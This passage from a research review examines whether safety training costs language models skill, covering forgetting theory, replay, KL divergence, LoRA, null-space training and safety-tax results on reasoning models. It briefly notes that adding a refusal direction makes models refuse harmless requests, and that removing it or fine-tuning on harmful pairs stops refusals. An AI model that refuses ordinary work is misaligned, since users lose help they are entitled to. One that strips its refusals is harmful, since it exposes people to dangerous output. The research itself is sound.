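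They then fine-tuned the aligned models on either 20,000 mathematics problems or 4,000 harmful question-and-answer pairs. From each new update they kept only the part that lay along the top directions, and compared this with keeping an equal number of randomly chosen directions. They measured mathematics by accuracy on GSM8K, and another model scored answers to harmful requests from 1 (least harmful) to 5. These are the results for two of the models when they kept half of the directions:

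| Model | Part of the update kept | GSM8K accuracy after mathematics training | Harm score after harmful training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | none | 0.20 | 1.74 |
| | random half | 0.25 | 2.09 |
| | top half | 0.26 | 2.61 |
| | all | 0.30 | 3.41 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | none | 0.47 | 1.55 |
| | random half | 0.53 | 1.78 |
| | top half | 0.55 | 1.92 |
| | all | 0.61 | 2.09 |

The top directions strengthened both kinds of training. Ponkshe and colleagues conclude that any update in these directions has a large effect, and that the directions have no special connection to safety. In Llama 2, however, the top half produced 52 per cent of the full rise in harm, compared with 21 per cent for the random half, while the figures for mathematics were closer, at 60 and 50 per cent. The top directions in that model may therefore have had some extra connection to harmfulness, although the mathematics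 percentages are rough because the accuracies were rounded to two decimals.

In a second experiment, a fifth of the training data was harmful and the rest was mathematics. Ponkshe and colleagues tried to filter out the harm by removing the part of the update along the top directions. Mathematical skill and harmfulness fell together, and mathematical skill fell faster than when they removed random directions. Comparing whole updates didn't reveal a separate safety region either, since the harmful updates never overlapped most with the alignment updates.

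They found the same mixing in the activations when they gave the models 5,000 mathematics prompts and two sets of 5,000 harmful prompts, and compared the main directions in which the activations varied. The directions for the two harmful sets sometimes overlapped less with each other than with those for mathematics. Another version of the study, *Safety Subspaces are Not Distinct*, sums up the results as "no evidence of a subspace that selectively governs safety".

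This is good evidence that safety and skill don't occupy separate sets of dimensions, but weaker evidence that safety must reduce skill. The experiments started with aligned models and added mathematics or harmful behaviour, so they didn't measure how much skill the models had lost when they became safe. Shared directions don't imply conflict, for the same reason that a high tax rate doesn't. When Ponkshe and colleagues trained aligned models on mathematics, the models still improved at it.

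The results are also compatible with earlier work that found a single refusal direction in a model's activations. Removing that direction stops the model from refusing harmful requests, and adding it makes the model refuse harmless ones. Ponkshe and colleagues accept this as evidence that a direction can control refusal in a particular model. They dispute that the direction belongs to a subspace that is specific to safety and remains stable under further training, though they tested only linear subspaces.

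Young's theory needs only the weaker claim, because it describes small changes to one model at one layer. But the directions may change as training continues, so later updates could affect a skill that looked safe at the start.

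## Why training can damage skills when there is room

Kirkpatrick and colleagues' network forgot one set of shuffled digits while learning another, although it had room for both. A linear model, one of the simplest systems that learn from examples, shows how this can happen and how much damage to expect.

### The smallest update that fits

A linear model has one weight for each number in its input, and its output is the dot product w · x of the weights and the input. Suppose it has p weights, gives the right outputs on its old inputs, and now trains on n new examples, where n is much smaller than p. For a new input x, the gradient of the squared error is a multiple of x. Every training step therefore adds a linear combination of the new inputs to w, so the total change, Δ, lies in their span, the set of all such combinations.

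Only one change in the span, Δ, fits all the new examples, and it is the smallest change that does. Any other change that fits them equals Δ plus a vector at right angles to every new input, which makes the change longer without affecting the new outputs. *How catastrophic can catastrophic forgetting be in linear regression?* (Evron, Moroshko and colleagues, 2022) builds its analysis of forgetting on this property.

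Training changes the output for an old input z by Δ · z. Only the part of z inside the span of the new inputs contributes to this change, and the part at right angles to the span contributes nothing. If z points in a random direction, the part inside the span has about n/p of z's squared length on average, because the span covers n of the p perpendicular axes. With 1,000 examples and a million weights, that is 0.1 per cent.

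The change in the output is small too. Suppose the new inputs are also random and of the same length as z, and training has to correct each new output by about e. The new inputs are then nearly at right angles to one another, and the mean squared change in an old output is about e² × n/p. With n/p at 0.001, a correction of 1 on every new example changes a typical old output by about 0.03, the square root of 0.001.

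The same reasoning applies to a neural network as long as its parameters move only slightly. The gradient of the network's output with respect to its parameters, which has one entry per parameter, takes the place of the input. The more the gradients for two texts overlap, the more training on one disturbs the output on the other. Sun and colleagues removed part of this overlap directly by filtering their safety updates.

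This is the best argument for premise 4 of the optimistic case, that training can find a harmless solution. But it assumes that the new inputs are unrelated to the old ones and that training makes the smallest update that works.

### Related inputs

A request for a bomb recipe and a request for a bread recipe share most of their grammar and some of their vocabulary, so their gradients probably overlap far more than random directions would. In the linear model, the damage that one new example does to the output on an old input is the correction the new example requires multiplied by the overlap between the two inputs.

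Suppose the old and new inputs both have length 1 and are separated by an angle θ, so their overlap is cos θ. The model starts from zero, learns the old example, then learns the new one. Evron and colleagues assume that one setting of the weights, with length at most 1, fits both examples. The correction on the new example is then at most sin θ. This is small when the inputs are very similar, because a model that has learned the old example is already nearly right on the new one.

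| Angle between the inputs | Largest correction | Overlap | Largest change in the old output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10° | 0.17 | 0.98 | 0.17 |
| 45° | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.50 |
| 80° | 0.98 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| 90° | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |

Training on a new task does the most damage when its inputs are moderately similar to the old task's. Evron and colleagues prove that, for tasks with many examples, a model is guaranteed not to forget, whatever the labels, only if every angle between the two tasks is 0° or 90°.

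A narrow constraint can do more damage than the table suggests, because it often requires different answers to similar inputs. A model should help with "How do I kill a process?" but not with "How do I kill my neighbour?" Suppose the old input is (1, 0), with a target of 1, meaning help. The new input is a unit vector at 10° to the old one, with a target of 0. The weights (1, −5.67) fit both examples exactly, so the model has room for both. But training starts from weights (1, 0) and uses only the new example. It lowers the new output from 0.98 to 0, but the old output also falls, from 1 to 0.03, so the model stops helping with the harmless request too.

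A learner that keeps training on both examples does reach weights that fit both, but slowly. If it alternates between them, fitting one exactly each time, the error on the old example takes about 23 rounds to halve.

More parameters don't necessarily help. Goldfarb, Evron and colleagues (2024), in *The Joint Effect of Task Similarity and Overparameterization on Catastrophic Forgetting*, took an arbitrary first task and made a second by rotating its inputs at random within a fraction α of the dimensions, with the same targets. If α is 1, the tasks are unrelated. Their formula for the worst-case forgetting, as a share of the old task's squared outputs, is then

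d/p + 2(d/p)² − (d/p)³

where d is the number of independent directions in the data. For d = 1,000 and p = 1,000,000 it gives 0.1 per cent, in line with the estimate above. But if α is less than 1 and p is far larger than d, forgetting approaches α²(1 − α)². The reason is again correction times overlap. A new input keeps a fraction 1 − α of its overlap with the old one, so the model already produces that fraction of the right output and has to correct the remaining α. At α = ½ the old output changes by a quarter of its value, and the squared change is 0.0625 however many parameters the model has.

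Goldfarb and colleagues found a similar pattern in a small neural network that learned handwritten digits, then the same digits with a central square of pixels shuffled. The network forgot most when the square was 16 to 24 pixels wide, or roughly a third to three quarters of the area of the 28-pixel-wide pictures. In much narrower networks, training on partly shuffled pictures caused about as much forgetting as training on fully shuffled ones.

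The order of training matters too. Evron and colleagues constructed sequences of tasks that could all be satisfied by a single setting of the weights, yet a model trained on each task once forgot almost everything by the end. When the tasks were repeated in a cycle or in random order, forgetting shrank towards zero. A developer who installs many constraints one after another could therefore see growing damage even if the constraints don't draw on a shared budget like the one in Canale's toy model.

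### Wider networks and smaller steps

Overlap should matter less in a wider network, since random directions in a larger space are closer to perpendicular. Mirzadeh, Chaudhry and colleagues tested this in *Wide Neural Networks Forget Less Catastrophically* (2021) by training image networks on several tasks in turn. One set of tasks used handwritten digits rotated by five different angles, and the other divided 100 classes of pictures into 20 groups. They measured forgetting as how far accuracy on each earlier task fell from its best value by the end of training.

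| Tasks | Width | Average forgetting (points) | Accuracy, tasks in turn | Accuracy, tasks together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotated digits | 32 | 36.9 | 65.9 | 91.2 |
| | 2,048 | 26.7 | 75.2 | 94.0 |
| Groups of pictures | 1× | 37.3 | 47.1 | 81.4 |
| | 8× | 29.4 | 59.7 | 84.8 |

The narrowest digit network has only about 26,500 parameters, but it reached 91.2 per cent when trained on all five rotations together. It therefore had room for all five, so most of the fall to 65.9 per cent must come from interference.

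Width reduced forgetting, but by much less than the random-input estimate suggests. The widest digit network has about 220 times as many parameters as the narrowest, yet its forgetting was only a little over a quarter lower. Forgetting also varied with shape among networks of similar size. On the groups of pictures, it was 29.4 points for a network with 10 layers and 3.72 million parameters, and 36.2 points for one with 28 layers and 3.58 million. If a shortage of parameters were the cause, forgetting should have been about equal in these two networks.

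Mirzadeh and colleagues prove the same point by comparing a linear model with a two-layer network that has no nonlinear step between its layers. Both can compute exactly the same functions, but for some pairs of tasks only the two-layer network forgets. This can happen because every input passes through the network's second layer, so correcting one output can alter the weights that another, unrelated input uses.

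Studies disagree about whether wider networks forget less. *Anatomy of Catastrophic Forgetting* (2020) reports almost no effect of width in three families of image networks, which trained for 30 passes through each of two tasks and reached zero training errors. Mirzadeh and colleagues used only five passes per task. The length of training may explain the difference, since *On the Disconnect Between Theory and Practice of Neural Networks* (2023) found that training to high accuracy increased average forgetting. A network that learns a task more accurately has more accuracy to lose. The 2023 paper also found that weights still moved a long way in networks wider than those in practical use, so a theory that predicts less forgetting by assuming small movements may not apply to them.

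The size of the training steps is easier to control than width. In the linear model, step size hardly matters, because every step stays in the span of the new inputs and training ends at the same weights if it converges. In a deeper network, the gradients change direction as the parameters move. A large step can carry the parameters well past the nearest solution, to one that fits the new examples equally well but disturbs more of the old behaviour.

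In *Forgetting in Language Models*, Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026) pre-trained models with 6 million parameters to the same loss on English text, then fine-tuned them to the same loss on Spanish at different learning rates. Lower fine-tuning rates caused less forgetting of English, but once the rate was low enough, halving it doubled the number of steps without reducing forgetting further. A high learning rate in pre-training also reduced later forgetting, which fits the evidence on fragile, overtrained models.

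### Do larger models forget less?

If forgetting were mainly displacement, larger models should forget less. The published results disagree:

- Ramasesh, Lewkowycz and Dyer (2022), in *Effect of scale on catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, found less forgetting in larger pre-trained models.
- Luo, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *An Empirical Study of Catastrophic Forgetting in Large Language Models During Continual Fine-tuning*, found more forgetting in larger models, which also started from higher scores.
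- Bethune, Grangier and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection*, found that small models could lose up to 80 per cent of their pre-training progress.
- Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5 models with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters on chemistry questions. The larger models started with better general scores, but the trade-off between learning chemistry and keeping old skills was the same at every size.
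- *CapTrack* (2026) found no steady relation between size and forgetting.
- Marek and colleagues found that larger models forgot less than smaller ones with the same pre-training loss.

Shenfeld and colleagues list the study by Luo and colleagues among those that found that larger models forget less, but Luo and colleagues reported that forgetting increased with size in the models they tested.

Much of the disagreement probably comes from how each study measured forgetting. Suppose a small model falls from 40 to 35 per cent on a four-way multiple-choice test, and a large one falls from 70 to 60. The large model has lost twice as many points. But guessing scores 25 per cent, so the small model has lost a third of its skill above chance (5 of 15 points) and the large one less than a quarter (10 of 45). Size therefore appears to make forgetting worse when measured in points, but to reduce it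 when measured as a share of skill above chance. Bethune and colleagues used a third measure, the amount of pre-training progress lost. Late in pre-training, even a small rise in loss can undo a great deal of progress.

The studies also held different things fixed. Marek and colleagues gave models of different sizes the same pre-training loss, which meant training the larger ones on less text. Their larger models therefore had two possible advantages, more parameters and fewer tokens per parameter. Shenfeld and colleagues compared finished models from one family and drew a curve through the best results from many training settings. This method estimates the trade-off a careful developer could reach at each size. A comparison that uses one recipe throughout also depends on whether the recipe suits the small models or the large ones.

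None of these results supports displacement as a general explanation. A 14-billion-parameter model has nearly five times the storage of a 3-billion-parameter one, but it lost about as much of its other skills when it learned to answer chemistry questions. The larger models that did forget less had more room, but their tasks may also have overlapped less.

### Mixing in old data

In the linear example with the two similar inputs, the model failed because it never saw the old example again. Replay solves this problem by mixing old data into the new training set. Marek and colleagues add a second term to the loss:

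total loss = loss on the new task + λ × loss on old data

The number λ sets how strongly training protects the old behaviour. The second term can be either the prediction error on old text or the KL divergence from the original model on that text.

Replay doesn't need to cover everything the model knows. Old texts overlap with one another too, so protecting the directions that a modest sample uses also protects the model's performance on other texts that use them. This may be why Bethune and colleagues found that mixing in just 1 per cent of pre-training data helped.

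Developers who don't have the original training data can use text generated by the model instead. Marek and colleagues trained a model with 2 million parameters on four tasks in turn: adding numbers, reversing digits, sorting digits, and adding modulo 1,000. With ordinary training, accuracy on the earlier tasks collapsed. They then tried having the model generate examples of the earlier tasks before each new stage and mixing those examples into the training data. With this method, the model showed no forgetting.

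They then fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, an open model with about a billion parameters, on about 200,000 examples of Verilog, a language for describing computer hardware. Given only the marker that opens a document, the model produced varied text resembling its pre-training data, including the start of a clinical trial report, an essay on Cinderella and Python code. A KL penalty on such text almost entirely prevented losses on three tests of science and general knowledge. Replaying another model's training data with ordinary prediction error caused more forgetting than no replay, perhaps because the model then had to learn a second unfamiliar set of texts.

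Restricting the update preserved old skills less well than replay did. In a test with a 205-million-parameter model, training with LoRA taught the model less mathematics than full fine-tuning and made it forget more of the general text. Nothing in LoRA's training prevents the update from damaging old skills.

Replay could not fix the problem in one case. Marek and colleagues pre-trained a 6-million-parameter model on 100 billion tokens, or about 17,000 tokens per parameter, then fine-tuned it on Spanish with the KL penalty. The more the penalty protected English, the less Spanish the model learned, whatever the value of λ. When pre-trained on 20 tokens per parameter, the same model improved at Spanish without getting worse at English. Small models trained to convergence on a mixture of both languages also could not reach a low loss on both, so the order of training did not cause the conflict.

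This is probably the clearest example of displacement in a language model, although Marek and colleagues inferred spare capacity from model size and training length rather than measuring it in bits. It involves a tiny, nearly saturated model and an entire language. A narrow constraint requires much less information than a language, and an 8-billion-parameter model trained on 15 trillion tokens has seen about a ninth as many tokens per parameter as the tiny model.

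### The dispute over KL divergence

Shenfeld and colleagues argue that forgetting can be predicted from one quantity, the KL divergence between the original and fine-tuned models on the new task. They trained dozens of versions of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics, chemistry or software tool use, some with supervised training and others with reinforcement learning. At similar scores on the new task, reinforcement learning left the old skills almost unchanged, while supervised training damaged them.

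To study the cause, researchers built a small task in which many answers are right. A network sees a handwritten digit and may name any digit of the same parity, so 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8 are all correct for a picture of a 4. The network had already learned to classify pictures of clothing, and the researchers measured how much of that skill it lost when trained on the digit task.

Suppose the original model gives each of the ten digits a probability of 0.1. Consider two ways of reaching 99 per cent accuracy on an even digit:

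- The model gives 0.198 to each even digit and 0.002 to each odd one. The KL divergence from the original is 1.6 (using natural logarithms).
- The model gives 0.982 to the digit 0 and 0.002 to each of the others. The divergence is 3.3.

Both models have learned the task, but the second has also acquired an unnecessary preference for 0. Supervised training on examples that always use 0 for even digits would teach that preference. Reinforcement learning only reweights the model's own answers, so it tends to preserve the relative frequencies of the correct ones. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, in an idealised setting, this process converges to the correct solution closest to the original model in KL divergence. They acknowledge that real networks don't meet all the conditions of the proof.

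In the digit task, a curve based on KL divergence accounted for 96 per cent of the variation in forgetting, while the size of the weight changes accounted for 34 to 58 per cent, depending on the measure. We would expect this from the linear model, in which even a large weight change does no harm if it is at right angles to the old inputs, but a small change along them does. In the language models, KL divergence accounted for 71 per cent of the variation.

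For each picture, Shenfeld and colleagues calculated the correct distribution of answers closest to the original model's, then used supervised training to teach the network that distribution. The network forgot even less than it did with reinforcement learning. Forgetting therefore seems to depend on which answers the model learns to give, and the choice of algorithm matters because it affects those answers.

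Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026), in *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, dispute how much even the source of the answers matters. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B to use software tools, using ordinary supervised training with several learning rates and batch sizes (the number of examples per step). They then tested nine kinds of earlier ability, including programming, mathematics and refusal of harmful requests. A run with a lower learning rate and smaller batches scored 1.03 points less on the new task than the most aggressive run, but retained 9.27 points more of the earlier abilities. The tool test has 97 questions, so 1.03 points is one question, yet a developer who chose settings by that score alone would have chosen the run that lost more of the earlier abilities.

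The researchers found the same pattern in Llama-3.1-8B. One supervised run matched reinforcement learning's score on the new task with essentially no loss of old skills. They also got similar results when they repeated their main analysis on a 14-billion-parameter model, and they conclude that limited capacity alone does not explain forgetting.

Careful settings did not remove every difference. Joshi and colleagues also tested self-distillation, in which the model writes its own answers and a copy of it that has seen the example answer guides the training. They chose the settings for each method by adding the gain on the new task to the change in old skills:

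| New task | Method | Gain on new task (points) | Loss of old skills (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry | supervised | 34.6 | 1.4 |
| | self-distillation | 37.0 | 3.2 |
| Bar exam questions | supervised | 23.3 | 9.9 |
| | self-distillation | 26.7 | 5.4 |

Supervised training was competitive with self-distillation on chemistry but clearly worse on the legal questions. With a loss of at most 3 points in old skills, supervised training gained 7.3 points on the legal questions, compared with 18.5 for self-distillation. Self-distillation also worked over a wider range of learning rates, though it too could do serious damage at high ones.

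The two accounts may be compatible. A low learning rate could reduce forgetting because it keeps the model closer to the original in KL divergence. Joshi and colleagues found that neither the distance the parameters had moved nor the loss on the new task separated harmful runs from harmless ones, but neither measure is the KL divergence that Shenfeld and colleagues propose as a predictor. It is also unclear why Shenfeld and colleagues' supervised runs caused so much forgetting, since they too tried several learning rates and batch sizes. The lowest rate they tried was 0.00001, so an even lower one might have done better.

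KL divergence on the new task could be a poor predictor of forgetting when a model learns a narrow constraint. Shenfeld and colleagues tested new skills for which the original model already produced some correct answers, whereas a model that used to answer requests for bombs must change its probabilities on those requests a great deal to refuse them. If the refusal rule is perfectly narrow, that change might cause no forgetting, so a developer would also need to measure the divergence on ordinary text.

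### Erased skills and unelicited ones

A model can fail a test because training erased a skill or because the test no longer elicits the skill. For example, a model fine-tuned on short answers may make mistakes in mathematics because it has stopped writing out its working, even though it still has the arithmetic skills.

Joshi and colleagues found signs of such losses, mostly in tests that require the model to write something, such as programs, mathematical solutions or answers in a specified format. Scores on multiple-choice tests of knowledge and common sense stayed comparatively stable. The two kinds of test also covered different subjects, so the researchers suggest testing the same abilities in both forms.

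Shenfeld and colleagues instead compared the models' internal representations. They gave the original and fine-tuned versions the same Wikipedia paragraphs and checked which paragraphs each version represented as similar. On a scale where 1 means the same pattern of similarities as the original, the model trained by reinforcement learning scored 0.94 and the supervised one 0.56. Supervised training had therefore changed more than the format of the answers. But a model can rearrange its representations without losing the information in them, so this measure doesn't show how much information supervised training erased.

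Measuring how quickly the skill returns is a more direct test. The developer briefly retrains the damaged model on a few examples of the old skill and gives the same training to a model that never had the skill. If the damaged model learns much faster, it must have kept part of the skill.

An even stricter version uses arbitrary facts. Suppose a model has stopped giving the birth dates of 1,000 invented people. We retrain it on 100 of them and ask about the other 900. If the dates are random, like those in Allen-Zhu and Li's biographies, each contains about 16 bits. The 900 missing dates then contain about 14,400 bits, and the retraining supplies none of them. If the model can give those dates again, they were still in its weights before the retraining.

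Such a recovery would rule out displacement as the cause of the original failure, because the dates would still be stored and taking up room. A failure to recover is harder to interpret. The dates could have been overwritten because the network was full, or because a badly directed update happened to change the weights that stored them, and the retraining itself could have damaged some dates that had survived.

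## What safety training has cost, and what removes the cost

If a remedy makes a model of the same size just as safe while preserving its skill, the original loss was not caused by a lack of capacity. The first large measurements of the alignment tax, in 2022, included such a remedy.

### InstructGPT and its repair

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, trained versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 with 1.3, 6 and 175 billion parameters to do what users asked. Contractors wrote sample answers for supervised training, then ranked several of the model's answers to the same request. A second network learned to predict the rankings, and reinforcement learning made highly ranked answers more likely. In comparisons with the original GPT-3, people preferred answers from the largest resulting model, InstructGPT, 85 per cent of the time.

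However, its scores fell on some standard tests, even in the version with 175 billion parameters. These tests covered answering questions about a passage (SQuAD and DROP), judging how a passage should continue (HellaSwag), and translating from French to English.

To recover the lost skills, Ouyang and colleagues mixed pre-training data back in. Each step combined the gradient from reinforcement learning with 27.8 times the gradient from predicting GPT-3's pre-training text. The drops in score shrank on every test, the HellaSwag score rose above GPT-3's, and people liked the answers as much as before. In the smallest model, which had 1.3 billion parameters, giving the old text enough weight returned SQuAD and DROP scores to their original level. That model therefore had enough capacity for both behaviours, and its scores on those two tests had fallen because the new training interfered with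 existing skills. In the main results, however, scores on SQuAD, DROP and translation still lagged behind GPT-3's.

Strengthening the KL penalty, which discourages the model from moving away from GPT-3, was less effective. Even at 100 times its usual strength, the penalty never fully restored the smallest model's scores, and the model learned the new behaviour much less well. The penalty acted on answers to users' requests, which rarely involved other languages or code, so it may have left much of the old behaviour free to change.

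These losses came from retraining how a model answers in general, which is a much broader change than adding a narrow constraint. A refusal rule did not cause them, because InstructGPT followed most instructions even when the result could be harmful.

### A loss in small models and a gain in large ones

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how researchers at Anthropic trained models of up to 52 billion parameters to be helpful and avoid harm. Crowdworkers asked for assistance in some conversations and tried to provoke harmful answers in others. Their choices between pairs of answers supplied the reward. The researchers then averaged the models' accuracy on seven tests of knowledge, language and common sense.

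Small models lost a lot of accuracy after safety training. Models with 13 and 52 billion parameters did better than before when the test gave them only the question, and about as well as before when it also gave them worked examples. The improvement probably came from learning what kind of answer was wanted, since worked examples give the same information to a model without safety training. It is therefore weak evidence that the training added knowledge or reasoning ability.

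Displacement would produce this pattern, but so would several other causes. Bai and colleagues suggest that larger models forget less during fine-tuning, though later studies dispute this. A larger model may also be better at the new task from the start and so need to change less. But even a very large model can lose skill, as the largest InstructGPT did with more than three times as many parameters as Anthropic's largest model. The two companies trained their models differently, so these results don't strictly contradict each other.

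The competition between behaviours appears more directly in the networks that rated the answers. A network trained only to recognise helpful answers did much worse than chance at recognising harmless ones, and vice versa. Training on a mixture taught both, and larger networks depended less on the exact proportions. This may be because the two behaviours compete for capacity in a small network. Alternatively, a small network may learn only a crude test of a good answer, such as whether it complies, and apply it to both kinds of conversation.

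### Large losses in reasoning models

Much larger losses have appeared in reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) used three such models, each with 32 billion parameters and descended from the same Qwen model. They fine-tuned all the weights in five passes through 1,000 harmful requests with sample responses. Every response in one dataset, DirectRefusal, has the same short piece of reasoning followed by a refusal, while the responses in the other, SafeChain, contain long reasoning.

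The table gives accuracy on GPQA, a multiple-choice test of graduate-level science, and the percentage of 1,000 harmful questions that each model answered harmfully.

| Model | GPQA before | GPQA after DirectRefusal | GPQA after SafeChain | Harmful before | Harmful after DirectRefusal | Harmful after SafeChain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| s1.1-32B | 58.6 | 35.4 | 51.5 | 60.4 | 0.8 | 30.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 55.6 | 40.4 | 54.6 | 50.7 | 6.3 | 42.1 |
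| LIMO-32B | 49.5 | 34.9 | 41.4 | 29.5 | 1.2 | 30.5 |

Training on DirectRefusal lowered GPQA scores by about 15 points in two of the models and by 23 in the third. Huang and colleagues also ran two mathematics tests on s1.1-32B. Its average over all three tests fell from 63.4 to 32.5 with DirectRefusal and to 56.3 with SafeChain. The Qwen model it was made from had averaged 40.8, so training on a thousand short refusals left s1.1-32B with a lower average than it had before it was trained to reason.

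The dataset contains far too little new information to explain this. Even if each of its 1,000 examples had 1,000 tokens, it would contain about 3.7 million bits, or 0.003 per cent of what a model with 32 billion parameters can store.

Training LIMO-32B on SafeChain lowered its GPQA score by 8 points without making it any safer. Storing or obeying a rule can't explain that loss, since by this measure the model didn't learn one.

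DirectRefusal probably teaches models something besides refusal. All its examples have the same short reasoning, and none contains a problem that needs a long solution, so a model could fit them by learning to think briefly about everything. Huang and colleagues did not test this explanation. It would account for SafeChain's smaller losses, but SafeChain also left the models much less safe, so the comparison isn't fair.

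### Refusals in the model's own words

If the wording of the training examples reduces general skill, rewriting them should help. In *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026) had the model rephrase its training examples in its own words before learning from them, treating the reasoning and the answer separately. A filter rejected versions that ran past 5,000 tokens or commented on the rewriting task, and kept the original wording instead.

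They tried this on s1.1-7B, a smaller version of s1.1-32B, with three safety datasets. Before safety training, the model averaged 57.8 on four reasoning tests and gave safe responses 38.3 per cent of the time on three safety tests.

| Safety data | Reasoning, original wording | Reasoning, rewritten | Safe responses, original wording | Safe responses, rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DirectRefusal | 18.5 | 48.7 | 99.5 | 96.3 |
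| STAR-1 | 40.7 | 44.1 | 98.4 | 98.1 |
| R1-ACT | 21.1 | 42.3 | 98.4 | 98.4 |

Rewriting recovered 30.2 of the 39.3 points lost with DirectRefusal, although the model also became slightly less safe. With R1-ACT, it recovered 21.2 of 36.7 points, and this comparison is cleaner because the safety scores are equal. The number of parameters and the harmful requests stayed the same, so limited capacity did not cause the part of the loss that rewriting recovered. With STAR-1, however, rewriting recovered only 3.4 of 17.1 points. Foreign wording therefore explains only part of the loss. Across the three comparisons, 9 to 16 points of the original reasoning score were still missing after rewriting.

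The two studies used the same DirectRefusal data and almost the same training settings, so we can roughly compare their results by model size. On MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, s1.1-32B fell from 91.6 to 48.8, losing 47 per cent of its score, while the 7-billion-parameter model fell from 81.4 to 10.2, losing 87 per cent. When the smaller model learned from the rewritten examples instead, it scored 65.6 and lost only 19 per cent, a smaller share than the large model lost with the original ones. The smaller model's greater loss on the original data again looks like displacement, but its result on the rewritten examples suggests that a loss that shrinks with size can be interference. The two teams ran the tests differently, so the exact percentages matter less than the gap between them.

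Some of the remaining drop in scores may not reflect lost skill. On MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test covering 14 subjects, the model trained on R1-ACT scored 4.3 per cent. Most questions have ten options, so guessing would score about 10 per cent. A model that does worse than guessing must often fail to give a usable answer, perhaps because it refuses or exceeds the limit of 5,000 tokens. Even before safety training, s1.1-7B scored only 28.7 per cent on this test, while the ordinary Qwen model of the same size scored 57.4 per cent.

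Xie and colleagues also found that the model moved further from its starting point and reasoned worse when trained on more examples in the original wording, but stayed closer and reasoned better when a larger share of the examples was rewritten. This fits the finding by Shenfeld and colleagues that forgetting depends on which of many acceptable answers a model learns to give. As few as ten examples were enough to make the model refuse effectively, which suggests that it already had most of what it needed to refuse.

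### Training with a rank of one

Restricting the update can also preserve reasoning, without changing the data. In *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs*, Xue and Mirzasoleiman (2025) fine-tuned three DeepSeek reasoning models (7, 8 and 14 billion parameters) on DirectRefusal, once fully and once with rank-1 LoRA on the feed-forward layers.

Full fine-tuning made the models safe but worse at reasoning. LoRA made them about as safe while preserving most of their ability in competition mathematics, science and programming. Some small losses remained, such as the 14-billion-parameter model's in programming and the 8-billion-parameter model's in mathematics. The 7-billion-parameter model improved on all the tests.

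Higher ranks did not improve the balance between safety and reasoning. To compare ranks, Xue and Mirzasoleiman saved each model after every pass through the data and kept the versions with the best combinations of test scores, so small differences between ranks may be luck. They also found that updating only the matrix that expands the activation vector in each feed-forward layer worked at least as well as updating all three of the layer's matrices. Updating 16 layers in the middle of the model worked nearly as well as updating all 48, and better than updating 16 early or late layers.

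To see how full fine-tuning differed, they measured the stable rank of its weight changes. The stable rank of a matrix is the sum of its squared singular values (the strengths of its independent directions) divided by the largest of those squares. It is 1 if the matrix acts along a single direction and 50 if it acts equally along 50. In most layers of the 14-billion-parameter model, the full fine-tuning update had a stable rank of about 40 to 100. Since a rank-1 update was enough to teach refusal, most of those directions were presumably unnecessary.

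A linear model shows how changing weights along unnecessary directions could erase a skill. Suppose the model's weights solve an old task perfectly, and the new task depends on different directions of the input. The new inputs also have faint noise along the old directions. The right answers to the new task don't depend on this noise, so any weight along an old direction adds a little error. If full fine-tuning continues until the error is as low as possible, it removes those weights and the model forgets the old task. Yet adding the new solution to the old weights would have solved both tasks almost perfectly.

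An update of rank r can't remove everything. If the new task needs rank q, then under the theory's assumptions the first q directions go to learning it, and only the excess, Δ = r − q, can do damage. At worst, the excess directions erase the Δ strongest directions of the old task. Let D be the stable rank of the old task's weights, which Xue and Mirzasoleiman call its intrinsic dimension. The strongest direction then has a share 1/D of the weights' total squared size, and no other direction has more, so

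share of the old task lost ≤ Δ / D

apart from terms that vanish as the noise gets fainter. With one excess direction, the limit is 83 per cent for D = 1.2, 6 per cent for D = 15.5 and 0.8 per cent for D = 118.5. These are the three values in their simulations. No rank worked for the first, only a narrow range for the second, and a wide range for the third.

Full fine-tuning probably does less damage than the theorem predicts, because the theorem assumes unlimited data and training that runs to convergence. Faint noise removes old weights slowly, and real training stops after a few passes over the data.

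LoRA also failed to give a good balance between safety and skill in one of their own experiments. They trained Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, which is not a reasoning model, to refuse harmful requests, and used three sets of short questions to measure instruction following. Their explanation is that instruction following has a lower intrinsic dimension than reasoning, so one excess direction destroys more of it. This is plausible, but they did not measure the dimension of either skill. The model was also far smaller than the other three, so its size or some other difference may be responsible. Testing a small reasoning model and a large instruction-following one would help to separate these explanations. Marek and colleagues also found that a model learning mathematics forgot more with LoRA than with full fine-tuning, which is another reason not to treat low rank as protection in itself.

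### Keeping the update away from general skills

A third approach allows large updates but excludes the directions that general tasks use. This is null-space training, and Niu, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating the Safety Alignment Tax with Null-Space Constrained Policy Optimization*, combined it with reinforcement learning. They presented the work at the International Conference on Learning Representations in 2026. For each weight matrix W, the method works as follows:

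1. Run 1,000 general questions about common sense, mathematics and code through the original model, and collect the vectors that W receives as the columns of a matrix K.
2. Find the directions in which these vectors have almost no component. These are the eigenvectors of KKᵀ with eigenvalues of at most 0.0005, and they form the columns of a matrix Û.
3. Multiply every safety gradient by ÛÛᵀ, which deletes the part outside those directions.

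The resulting change in the weights, Δ, satisfies ΔK ≈ 0. It follows that (W + Δ)K ≈ WK, so the matrix produces almost exactly the same outputs for the sampled questions as before.

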